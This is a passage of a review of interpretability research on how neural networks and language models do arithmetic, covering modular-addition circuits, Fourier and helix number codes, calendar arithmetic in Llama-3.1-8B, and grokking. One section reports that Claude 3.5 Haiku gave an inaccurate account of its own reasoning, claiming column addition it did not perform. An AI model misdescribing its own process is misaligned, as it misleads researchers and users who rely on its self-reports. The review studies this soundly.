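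This account also explains a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues reported. S5 has two families of 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learn one much more often than the other. The more common family needs a set of only 5 vectors, while the other needs 10. A complete circuit uses a neuron for every pair of vectors, so it takes at least 25 neurons for the more common family and at least 100 for the other.

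Wu and colleagues also held explanations to a stricter standard. Researchers can measure a small network's accuracy by trying every input, but if they understand how the network works, they should be able to use that understanding to guarantee a level of accuracy in less time. The team turned the coset explanation into a program for computing such a guarantee, but it guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any of the 100 networks they trained on S5. A program based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, many of which did not match the explanation.

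A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices that may be too pessimistic. But the team also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network they knew could not fit the coset explanation, and the results again appeared to support it. Passing those tests is therefore weaker evidence for the explanation than it had seemed.

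### Attempts at unification since 2025

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset accounts are all versions of one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so a network cannot use the Chinese remainder theorem directly, but it can use an approximate version. At each frequency, neurons respond to a group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. A second frequency groups the numbers differently, so few numbers belong to both groups. On the twelve-hour clock, the best answers for 8 + 6 at frequency 1 are 1, 2 and 3. At frequency 5 they are 2, 7 and 9, so the only answer on both lists is 2,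 the correct sum.

This theory predicts that a network should need only about as many frequencies as the logarithm of the modulus. The team found this in Clock networks, Pizza networks and plain MLPs, for both prime and composite moduli. In MLPs with one to four layers, they could also replace the input to every neuron with a sum of simple waves and keep 100% accuracy.

McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that an abstract algorithm can be implemented in different ways, much as two programs can search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. This makes the unification less impressive than it sounds, because a looser description fits more networks and gives less information about what any one of them computes. The team tested the algorithm only on modular addition. They suggested that it extends to other groups, based partly on Stander and colleagues' finding of cosets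 in networks trained on permutations.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock does not occur in practice. They downloaded the trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped the MLP neurons by frequency, and looked at each group's inputs. If the attention layer had already added the angles, as the Clock requires, these inputs should trace out a circle. In both networks, the inputs filled a disc, as expected for the Pizza. The Clock network's neurons were also most active when a and b were close together, a kind of dependence that Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza.

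The two teams measured different parts of the network. Zhong and colleagues based their distance test on the final scores, where the two networks differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at what enters the MLP, where the networks look nearly the same. The networks may therefore start with the same method and differ in how well they later correct for distance. Whether that counts as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" is meant to cover. Either way, the uncertainty is about step 2, since both accounts start with numbers on circles and end with sums of cosines.

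### Expectations about other networks

This case encouraged people to expect that networks learn clean algorithms. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues wrote that several recent studies had suggested that networks reliably rediscover known algorithms for well-understood tasks, and they intended their own results as a correction. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still summarized the case by saying that analysis recovers the learned algorithm, which they described as trigonometric identities that implement modular addition.

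People also came to expect that researchers can read such algorithms from a network's weights. But Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis had taken a lot of manual effort and that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks. Stander and colleagues were more pessimistic. Even with a small network, every possible input and a well-developed branch of mathematics to help them, they found it very difficult to be confident in their conclusions, and they expected real models to be harder to analyze.

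The third expectation is that different networks learn the same algorithm, which researchers call universality. Chughtai and colleagues wrote that if universality holds, insights from small models will transfer to the most advanced ones. If it doesn't, they wrote, researchers may still learn some general principles from small models, but they should focus on automated methods that work directly on the models they care about.

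Their own results were mixed. They distinguished a strong form of universality, in which similarly trained networks learn the same features and circuits, from a weak form, in which networks share principles but apply them in somewhat arbitrary ways. In 50 training runs on S5 that differed only in their random starting point, the networks learned different families of matrices, and different numbers of them. They took this as evidence against the strong form and for the weak one. The later disputes undermine their evidence for the weak form, because it relied on every network using their matrix algorithm. But the evidence against the strong form doesn't depend on which account is right, since networks trained on modular addition also learn different frequencies from one run to the next.

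Chughtai and colleagues still hoped that researchers might one day draw up a "periodic table" of the features that networks can learn. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, however, suggest that if small networks can learn completely different circuits for a single task, a large language model might contain several of them at once, and finding one would not show how the model does the task.

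## How language models add numbers and count months

The modular-addition networks suggest that a language model might add numbers by turning them into angles, as in the Clock algorithm. But ordinary sums don't wrap around at 113, and small transformers that learn long sums digit by digit learn a method much closer to the column addition taught in school. So toy models support two quite different expectations about how language models do ordinary addition. For questions about months and weekdays, which do wrap around, they suggest that a language model would use angles.

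### Column addition in small transformers

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a small transformer on sums such as 11811 + 22222, with a separate token for each digit. There are 10 billion sums of this length, according to *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), so researchers can't try them all as they can with addition modulo 113. But anyone can work out the right answer to any of them, and the method taught in school suggests what to look for inside the network. In that method, you add the two digits in a column, decide whether the column produces a carry, and add any carry from the column to its right.

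To see when the network did this work, Quirke and Barez switched off all its attention heads, one step at a time. Doing this at a later step mainly caused errors in a single digit of the answer, and each successive step affected the next digit the network writes. The network was working out each digit one step before writing it.

Carrying is hard because the network writes the leftmost digit first, while carries start on the right. In 55555 + 44448, the last column produces a carry that passes through four columns that each sum to 9, so the first digit of 100003 depends on the last pair of digits. The algorithm that Quirke and Barez described checks for carries only from one and two columns back, which is not enough for a run this long.

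Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) found in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* that four networks handle such runs in two stages. The networks first record whether each column produces a carry by itself, and combine these records into the final carries only when they write the answer. When the team swapped in activations that changed only the deciding carry, the affected digit of the answer changed and the others did not.

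Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that two-layer networks split addition into steps in a similar way. The first layer mostly added the digits in each column. In the second layer, attention determined which columns needed a carry, and the MLP added it. Kruthoff also reported suggestive evidence of the same split in three language models with 7 billion parameters.

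However, many language models don't receive numbers as separate digits. Llama-3.1-8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, and GPT-J has one for every number up to 361. Given 27 + 45, these models receive one token for 27 and another for 45. They could still recover the digits internally, but the input doesn't require it. Most of the evidence about language models comes from sums of this kind, so it provides little information about models such as Gemma-2-9B that read one digit at a time.

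### Fourier features in pretrained models

A Fourier feature encodes a number as the sine and cosine of an angle that repeats with a fixed period. With period 10, for example, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 have the same angle. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gave the first substantial evidence that models trained on text use such features to add.

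Their main model was GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, written as short questions, until it got 99.74% of new sums right. They also read out its best guess after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the guesses were usually wrong but often within 10 of the answer, and later layers corrected them.

The team found two kinds of contribution to the answer. Some parts of the model favoured all numbers of about the right size. Others favoured all numbers with the right remainder, such as every even number when the answer was 108. The remainders corresponded to waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. To test whether the model relied on these waves, the team filtered them out of the outputs of the MLPs, the attention layers or both, and measured accuracy again:

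| Waves removed | From MLPs | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Short periods (about 10 or less) | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The mistakes also fitted this account. Without long waves in the MLPs, answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without short waves in attention, answers were off by less than 6.

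Zhou and colleagues then trained the same architecture from random starting weights on only these sums. The resulting model reached 94.44% accuracy and showed no sign of Fourier features. A smaller version of GPT-2 trained this way reached only 53.95%. But when they gave it the pretrained model's vectors for number tokens and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

This result makes it harder to choose a toy model. Modular addition suggested the right kind of number code for a language model doing ordinary addition. A network trained only on ordinary addition would have suggested the wrong code, even though its task seems more relevant.

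The main model had extra training on sums, which weakens this evidence, so the team also tested GPT-J and Phi-2 without such training. Each model got four worked examples in the prompt, and both showed waves with similar periods. The team couldn't look inside GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but when those models made mistakes, their answers were always off by a multiple of 10. This is much weaker evidence of waves, because a person who forgets to carry also ends up off by 10.

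### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argued that language models use the toy model's algorithm as well as its number code. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, again without extra training. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

In GPT-J, the vectors for numbers repeated with periods 2, 5 and 10, but they also had a direction along which numbers simply increased. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two in a formula, in which the vector for a number a is a weighted sum of

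a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With a single period, these values trace a helix, so each number is a little further around and a little higher than the one before. The team called the full formula, which has four periods, a generalized helix. They chose period 100 partly because it was strong in the data and partly because we write numbers in base 10.

The sum 27 + 45 shows why this code is useful for addition. On each circle, a network can add the positions of the two numbers, starting again from zero after a full turn:

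| Period | Position of 27 | Position of 45 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 27 | 45 | 72 |

The short periods show that the answer is even and ends in 2, and the long period shows that it is around 72. As in modular addition, the shorter periods help separate neighbouring answers.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching. They ran a model on a sum such as 27 + 45, then changed the first number and ran it again. In the second run, they replaced the vector for the changed number with the helix formula's version of 27. If the formula captures what the model needs, the logit of 72 should rise. They compared this with patching in the model's actual vector, and with a baseline from principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most.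 Like the helix, the baseline had nine dimensions. These are the largest rises that they found at any layer of GPT-J:

| Task | Actual vector | PCA | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Find x if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

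For addition, the helix beat PCA, a baseline that was free to use any nine directions. The helix also worked for numbers left out when fitting the formula. It failed when the team shuffled the order of the numbers, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. But it did worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the simple equation, so the vectors for numbers must contain something useful that the helix leaves out.

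In GPT-J, the team found that a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14–18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19–27 turn that into an answer. At some layers, a nine-parameter helix for the sum captured the information the model used at the last token better than 27 PCA directions did.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence does not fully support their conclusion that all three models use the Clock algorithm. They could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, which is also the disputed step in the modular-addition networks. The helix for the sum also fitted less well in Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the three at addition, and they thought this model might use other algorithms too.

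The team also checked whether GPT-J makes carrying mistakes. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. If GPT-J were forgetting to carry, the answers that were 10 too low should mostly come from sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more. The team found no such pattern. So these errors probably have another cause, even though they look like mistakes in column addition. The team suspected the step that reads the answer from the helix.

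### A bag of heuristics

A few months before the helix paper, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J add, subtract, multiply and divide, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. The bag is a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers slightly more likely.

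Researchers first used activation patching to find the components that matter for arithmetic, which accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance by their measure. In the middle and late MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough. They then plotted when each of these neurons was active. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Another type is active when the first number is even. Enough of these rules together can single out the answer, 158.

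The team sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types like these. To test whether the types matter, they removed all neurons of one type and compared accuracy on sums where that type's rule applied with accuracy on sums where it didn't. Accuracy fell more where the rule applied, dropping an average of 29 points from about 95%. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. Accuracy fell much further when the team removed neurons from several of the types that applied to a particular sum.

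The models' mistakes were harder to explain. On average, more rules applied to the sums Llama3-8B got wrong than to the sums it got right. The neurons gave the right answer only slightly less total support on the sums it got wrong.

These findings conflict less with the helix than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that is active for even numbers has period 2, and one that is active for answers ending in 5 has period 10. A neuron that is active for answers between 150 and 180 has a similar role to a wave with a long period. Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied individual neurons in GPT-J and described the inputs to the important ones as sums of waves. Replacing the real inputs with these sums preserved about 75% of the accuracy. So a neuron can follow a simple rule and also be part of a calculation with angles. The same ambiguity exists in the modular-addition networks, where the overlapping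 groups of numbers that McCracken and colleagues described could also be called a bag of heuristics.

The accounts differ on whether neurons must coordinate. If a model adds angles, neurons with the same period should work together so that their combined output points to the correct position on a circle. An unordered collection of rules need not involve such coordination. Nikankin and colleagues' tests couldn't determine whether the neurons coordinate, because removing neurons shows that they are important but not how their outputs combine.

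The accounts also differ in scope. Nikankin and colleagues studied four operations and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. They accepted that models use Fourier features but considered them only part of the mechanism, and the helix's poor results on multiplication and division support this view. Their categories also have limits, because they chose the types by eye and counted a neuron as a match if the overlap was above 60%.

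Language models may not rely on a single mechanism for a task such as addition. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a model's output usually comes from several parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others, and that different combinations of them may be enough for the same task. On this view, evidence that a model uses angles to add numbers doesn't rule out that it also uses separate shortcuts for the same sums.

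### What Claude 3.5 Haiku does and what it says

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, by tracing how features in the model affect one another and the final answer. For 36 + 59, they found two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95.

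This resembles the division that Zhou and colleagues found between rough size and exact remainder. But the feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorized addition table, which is closer to Nikankin and colleagues' description than to a rotation. The tracing method is probably biased towards such descriptions because it breaks the calculation into separate features. It might split a smooth rotation into many such entries.

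When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. It had not actually computed the answer that way. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to find its own way of doing it. Its explanation happens to match what the small digit-by-digit transformers do. A researcher who expected column addition and checked by asking the model would have wrongly concluded that the toy result also held for the large model.

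### Months on a circle

Calendar questions match the modular-addition toy model more closely than ordinary addition does, because months repeat every 12. For example, six months after August is 8 + 6 modulo 12, which is 2, or February.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B store the days of the week and the months in order around circles, which fits the way both repeat. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. They grouped directions that pointed in similar ways and looked at the activations each group produced. In each model, one group produced the circle of days and another produced the circle of months.

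Engels and colleagues also asked whether such a circle was one feature. A two-dimensional pattern could instead be two unrelated features, such as latitude and longitude, or a mixture of features that are never active together. They therefore called a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift of the axes could split it in either of these ways. The weekday circle came closer to meeting this condition than typical groups did.

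An obvious guess is that the model adds months by moving around the circle. August is two-thirds of the way around, and adding six months is another half turn, which leads to February. Two years before the most detailed test of this idea, Engels and colleagues wrote that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use "these exact circles" for modular arithmetic with days and months.

### The test in Llama-3.1-8B

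Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Arithmetic in the Wild* by asking Llama-3.1-8B questions about months, weekdays and hours, with plain sums for comparison. They agreed that rotation was the natural hypothesis and confirmed that the model represents the months on a circle at the token for the input month. But the model adds 6 + 8 = 14 in base 10, as it would for a plain sum, and then maps 14 to February.

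The model's mistakes were an early sign of this. If it were rotating around a circle, it shouldn't matter where the year starts. But the model was always right when the count didn't go past December, and its accuracy fell to 55% when it did. Larger numbers being harder in general could explain part of that drop. But even for sums between 12 and 24, accuracy was only 68.1%.

To find where the calculation happens, the team used a version of activation patching that replaces only a small part of a vector. They searched for a few directions (8 out of 4,096 for months) that carry one piece of information. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the starting month or the number of months separately. Just after the MLP, they could change the answer but could no longer change the starting month cleanly, so this MLP seems to combine the starting month with the number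 of months. The same was broadly true for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

The evidence so far doesn't rule out rotation, since a model could perform the rotation in layer 18. Patching between different kinds of question provides stronger evidence.

The team took the model's layer 18 activations for 6 + 8 and inserted them into an unrelated question about months. The model then tended to answer "February". The success rate was about the same as the model's normal accuracy for months, and at least 40% for each of the three calendar and clock tasks.

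The team then took the activations for "six months after August" and inserted them into an unrelated sum. The model tended to answer 14, which is 6 plus 8 for August. It gave the expected number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The inserted activations never made it answer with a month.

The second experiment is especially hard to reconcile with rotation. Counts of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they are the same point on a twelve-month circle. A model that rotated around that circle would already have lost the difference between them. But patching in a question with a count of 3 produced 3, and one with a count of 15 produced 15.

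This experiment also showed that when Llama-3.1-8B gets a month question wrong, it has often added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month. For example, it gets "twenty months after October" wrong, where the total is 30 and the answer is June. When the team patched from month questions that the model had answered wrongly, the correct total still appeared in 63% of cases.

The team could find the circle of input months throughout the model. But at the last token, where the model produces its answer, they could not reliably find a circle of output months until layers 22–25, several layers after the answer appeared. This also suggests that the output circle is part of the output format rather than the place where the model adds.

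### The 28 neurons that add

Most of the work in layer 18 comes from 28 neurons, or about 0.2% of its MLP. Feucht and colleagues chose them because their outputs pointed strongly along the directions that carried the answer to plain sums. Sixteen of them also met this standard for months, and 15 did for weekdays. The team measured accuracy after setting these 28 neurons to zero, and again after setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero:

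| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The figures for months, weekdays and hours cover questions that count forward by at most one full cycle. Accuracy stays well above chance without the 28 neurons, so other parts of the model must be able to do some of the calculation.

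The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. No group has period 12 for months, 7 for weekdays or 24 for hours. Within a group, each neuron's output acts as an arrow on the circle for that period, and the arrows add up to one that points to the sum's position on that circle. When the model is asked for the time four hours after 18:00, the period-10 arrows together point to 2 and the period-2 arrows point to even, which matches the correct answer, 22.

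This is the coordination that would distinguish adding angles from an unordered bag of rules. Although the neurons combine to give the correct angle, individual neurons still follow simple rules, much as Nikankin and colleagues described. Two of the 28, for example, only track whether the sum is odd or even. Removing just those two made the model more likely to choose a neighbouring answer of the wrong parity.

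The study also suggests how Llama-3.1-8B might perform the multiplication that was hard to locate in the modular-addition networks. Unlike the ReLU neurons in those networks, Llama's neurons are gated, so each one takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading mainly followed the starting hour and the other mainly followed the number of hours to add. For plain sums, however, both readings mixed the two numbers, so this explanation covers only part of what the neurons do.

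As a final check, the team trained probes for these periods on plain sums alone, then used them to push the activations for calendar questions towards a chosen total. On average, the model's answers moved to the matching month, weekday or hour. But the team had to make the signals ten times their usual strength, and the method still largely failed on some questions, such as "three months after January".

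### How far the result goes

The evidence is strongest for months and hours. For weekdays, the patching results made sense only if Monday counted as 5, but the pushing experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues said they don't understand how the model numbers the days and are confident only that the same neurons help with the calculation.

They also studied only one model, and only questions that count forwards. They did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, which is the one step where it has to reduce a number modulo 12. That step could still involve some kind of rotation.

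Their result is consistent with some of what Engels and colleagues found. The model may well read the starting month from the circle. If it does, moving August to September on the circle should change the answer whether the model then rotates or adds 6 + 9 in base 10. An intervention on the input month can therefore show that the model uses the circle without showing that it adds by rotating around it.

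The circle may not even represent time continuously. Engels and colleagues reported that it does, with early and late times of day shifting a weekday towards its neighbours. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B too, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. Pushing the activations along the circle also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. When the team moved them all the way around, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Other researchers trace the circular arrangement to patterns in the text that models learn from, so its existence is weak evidence of how a model calculates.

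The number code from modular addition therefore also appears in language models. The small networks' frequencies varied from one training run to the next, whereas GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B all use periods 2, 5 and 10, which suit numbers written in base 10. Llama-3.1-8B, at least, does not use the expected algorithm for cyclic tasks. It adds angles, but on circles for base-10 numbers, even when the question is about the twelve months of the year.

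## Grokking and the expectation of sudden learning

Modular arithmetic also shaped how researchers expect models to learn. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, using half of the possible problems for training and the rest for testing. The network got almost every training problem right within 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalising to the test problems until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get almost all of them right. The test loss rose for most of the first 100,000 steps, so anyone using it to decide when to stop training would have stopped far too early.

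This famous curve is an extreme case, from a network the team trained without weight decay to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. They also found that long delays were typical only when the training set was close to the minimum size needed for generalisation. In that range, on the task of combining reorderings of five objects, 1% less data made the median network take 40–50% longer to generalise. With more data, training and test accuracy rose more closely together.

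### Gradual change beneath the jump

Nanda and colleagues looked for hidden progress during the delay in their addition network. They already knew that the finished network used waves of five frequencies, so they could go back to saved copies from earlier in training and check how much those waves contributed. They used two measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after removing everything from the network's scores except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five frequencies. It is low if the waves are enough to give the right answers.
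- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums after removing only those waves. It is low if the network can get these sums right without the waves, as it can when it has memorised them. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five does little damage.

Together with the ordinary test loss, these measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Passes through the data | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
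|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network therefore built most of its method for adding while its test loss was still flat. The memorised answers were interfering with its answers to new sums, and test loss dropped only when weight decay removed them. Four more runs went through the same phases. All finished memorising after about 1,400 passes but generalised at different times.

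Restricted and excluded loss are progress measures, meaning quantities that change fairly smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour and are causally linked to it. They are limited as a warning system because the team had to analyse the finished network to know which frequencies to track. The team suggested calculating excluded loss for all 56 frequencies and taking the highest value, but even that requires knowing that the network will use waves to add.

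### Why networks memorise first

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explained the delay as a competition between two solutions. With weight decay, training minimises

prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the decay. Even when every training answer is right, the network can lower its prediction loss by making the right answers' logits larger, but this usually takes larger weights. Training therefore favours the solution that produces large logits from small weights, which the team called the more efficient one.

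Memorising gets less efficient as the training set grows, because each new example adds to what the network must store. A general method for addition stays equally efficient however many sums the network sees. So there should be a critical training set size above which the general method is more efficient. Grokking happens above that size if the network also memorises faster than it learns the general method.

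The team tested this reasoning in a small simulation with two fixed lookup tables, a general one that was correct on all examples and another that was correct only on the training examples. Training could change only the weight given to each table. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation grokked. When both tables were learned equally fast, test loss fell immediately. When the general table was less efficient, test loss never fell.

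The theory also predicted that a network that has already generalised should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small enough subset of the data. Nobody had reported this before Varma and colleagues found it in addition modulo 113. Test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero below a certain subset size, and that size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay, again as predicted. They also looked for networks that would generalise only partially, with the memorising and generalising solutions evenly matched. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did this, including one that ended with 83% test accuracy.

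Confirming new predictions is much stronger evidence than fitting a story to a known curve. But this explanation depends on weight decay, and Power and colleagues' famous network was trained without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that their account is incomplete, and suggested that ordinary training may also push networks toward efficient solutions, though more weakly than weight decay does.

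### Conditions that remove the delay

Several fairly small changes make the delay disappear. When Nanda and colleagues trained their network on at least 60% of the possible sums, it generalised immediately. Addition modulo 401 showed no delay even with 30% of the sums, probably because 30% of a much larger table is still many examples.

The way numbers are represented in a network's input also affects grokking. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) gave a simple network the sines and cosines that modular-addition networks normally have to discover, and it memorised and generalised at the same time. Starting a larger network with number vectors from a smaller, only partly successful one also nearly eliminated the delay between memorising and generalising. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) eliminated grokking on algorithmic tasks and induced it on images, language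 and molecules by controlling the overall size of the weights. Grokking can therefore occur outside arithmetic, but it depends on the training set-up.

The condition most relevant to language models is fresh data. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on five-digit addition, with new random sums at every step. Training and test loss stayed together, so there was no grokking, but the loss still fell in several distinct stages as the network learned different digits of the answer. When they limited the training data to 700 sums, the network grokked, with test loss falling later than training loss. They found the same pattern on two other tasks.

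Sudden improvement and delayed generalisation are therefore separate phenomena. A model that rarely sees the same example twice may still improve suddenly, but there is much less reason to expect it to fit its training data long before it generalises.

### What researchers expected of large models

The idea that large models gain abilities suddenly came from research on model size as well as from grokking. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Emergence in this sense is a difference between models of different sizes, whereas grokking is a change in one network during training. Nanda and colleagues proposed that hidden progress measures could help researchers understand and predict both kinds of sudden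 change.

They wrote that they had no general way to predict when a jump would happen. But they thought it relatively plausible that small models would at least help researchers design measures for parts of a large model's behaviour.

The expectation of sudden learning is compatible with smooth overall progress. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which a model learns many separate abilities, each perhaps abruptly. Because these abilities matter for different amounts of text, their combined effect on the loss can still be smooth.

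### Jumps that come from the metric

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score answers, even though the model is improving steadily. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right. If its chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%.

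This explains some reported cases but probably not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a smooth score can measure the wrong thing. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can assign more probability to the right option without getting better at telling it from the wrong ones. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scored models by their loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, a measure with no threshold. Models that differed only in their random seed still fell into separate clusters of success and failure.

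*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects, more practically, that people often care whether the whole answer is right, and that researchers may identify the smooth metric only after seeing the jump. The second point applies equally to restricted loss, which Nanda and colleagues could define only once they understood the finished network. In grokking, though, the test loss also drops suddenly, so the jump is not an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring.

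### How pretraining differs

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same 3,800 or so sums 40,000 times. A language model is usually trained on its text about once, and that text mixes spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else. There is also no held-out set of examples of a single task, so researchers can't make the usual comparison between training and test accuracy.

Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking gives another reason for caution. It requires one solution that is learned quickly but is inefficient and another that is learned slowly but is efficient, with nothing in between. They expected language models to learn many circuits with a wide range of learning speeds and efficiencies, which would make a single sharp switch less likely. Researchers looking for grokking in pretraining have had to redefine it.

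### A 7-billion-parameter language model

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) studied ten evenly spaced training checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It used 10,000 samples of training text and 10,000 benchmark samples for each of four domains: mathematics, code, common-sense questions and organic chemistry.

They counted a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. They measured generalisation by accuracy on benchmark questions, after briefly fine-tuning each copy of the model to follow instructions. Grokking meant that benchmark accuracy rose well after the loss on related training text had levelled off. To decide which texts and questions were related, they grouped the texts by when the model memorised them and the questions by when it began to answer them correctly and consistently, then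 matched groups with similar content.

Each matched group grokked after its own delay, rather than the whole model grokking at one moment. Groups that the model memorised later tended to have longer delays. The model had to memorise much more text before its accuracy rose in mathematics and code than in the other two subjects.

This is probably not the same phenomenon as in modular addition. Because OLMoE saw most texts only once, its loss on a text could become low before it had trained on that text. Li and colleagues acknowledged that earlier work might call this generalisation rather than memorisation. A delay between predicting mathematical text well and solving mathematical problems may also occur just because solving problems is harder.

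The team also looked for a sign of progress inside the model. Each layer of OLMoE sends a token to a few of its many small networks, called experts. The team listed the main experts each text used, layer by layer, and counted the changes needed to turn one text's list into another's. After memorisation, these lists became more alike. Across the four subjects, the average difference between lists correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98, compared with −0.07 to 0.79 for training loss.

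These numbers are impressive, but they come from at most ten copies of one model and cover only the period after accuracy began its sustained rise. Any two quantities that move steadily over such a period will be strongly correlated. The team's second measure, of how smoothly a text's route runs from layer to layer, is hard to interpret because their formula gives smoother routes lower values, but they treat higher values as better when reporting their results.

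### Five grammatical phenomena

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original definition by building a substitute for the missing test set. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of web text, saving a copy every 100 steps. They then tested whether each copy gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an almost identical ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50%.

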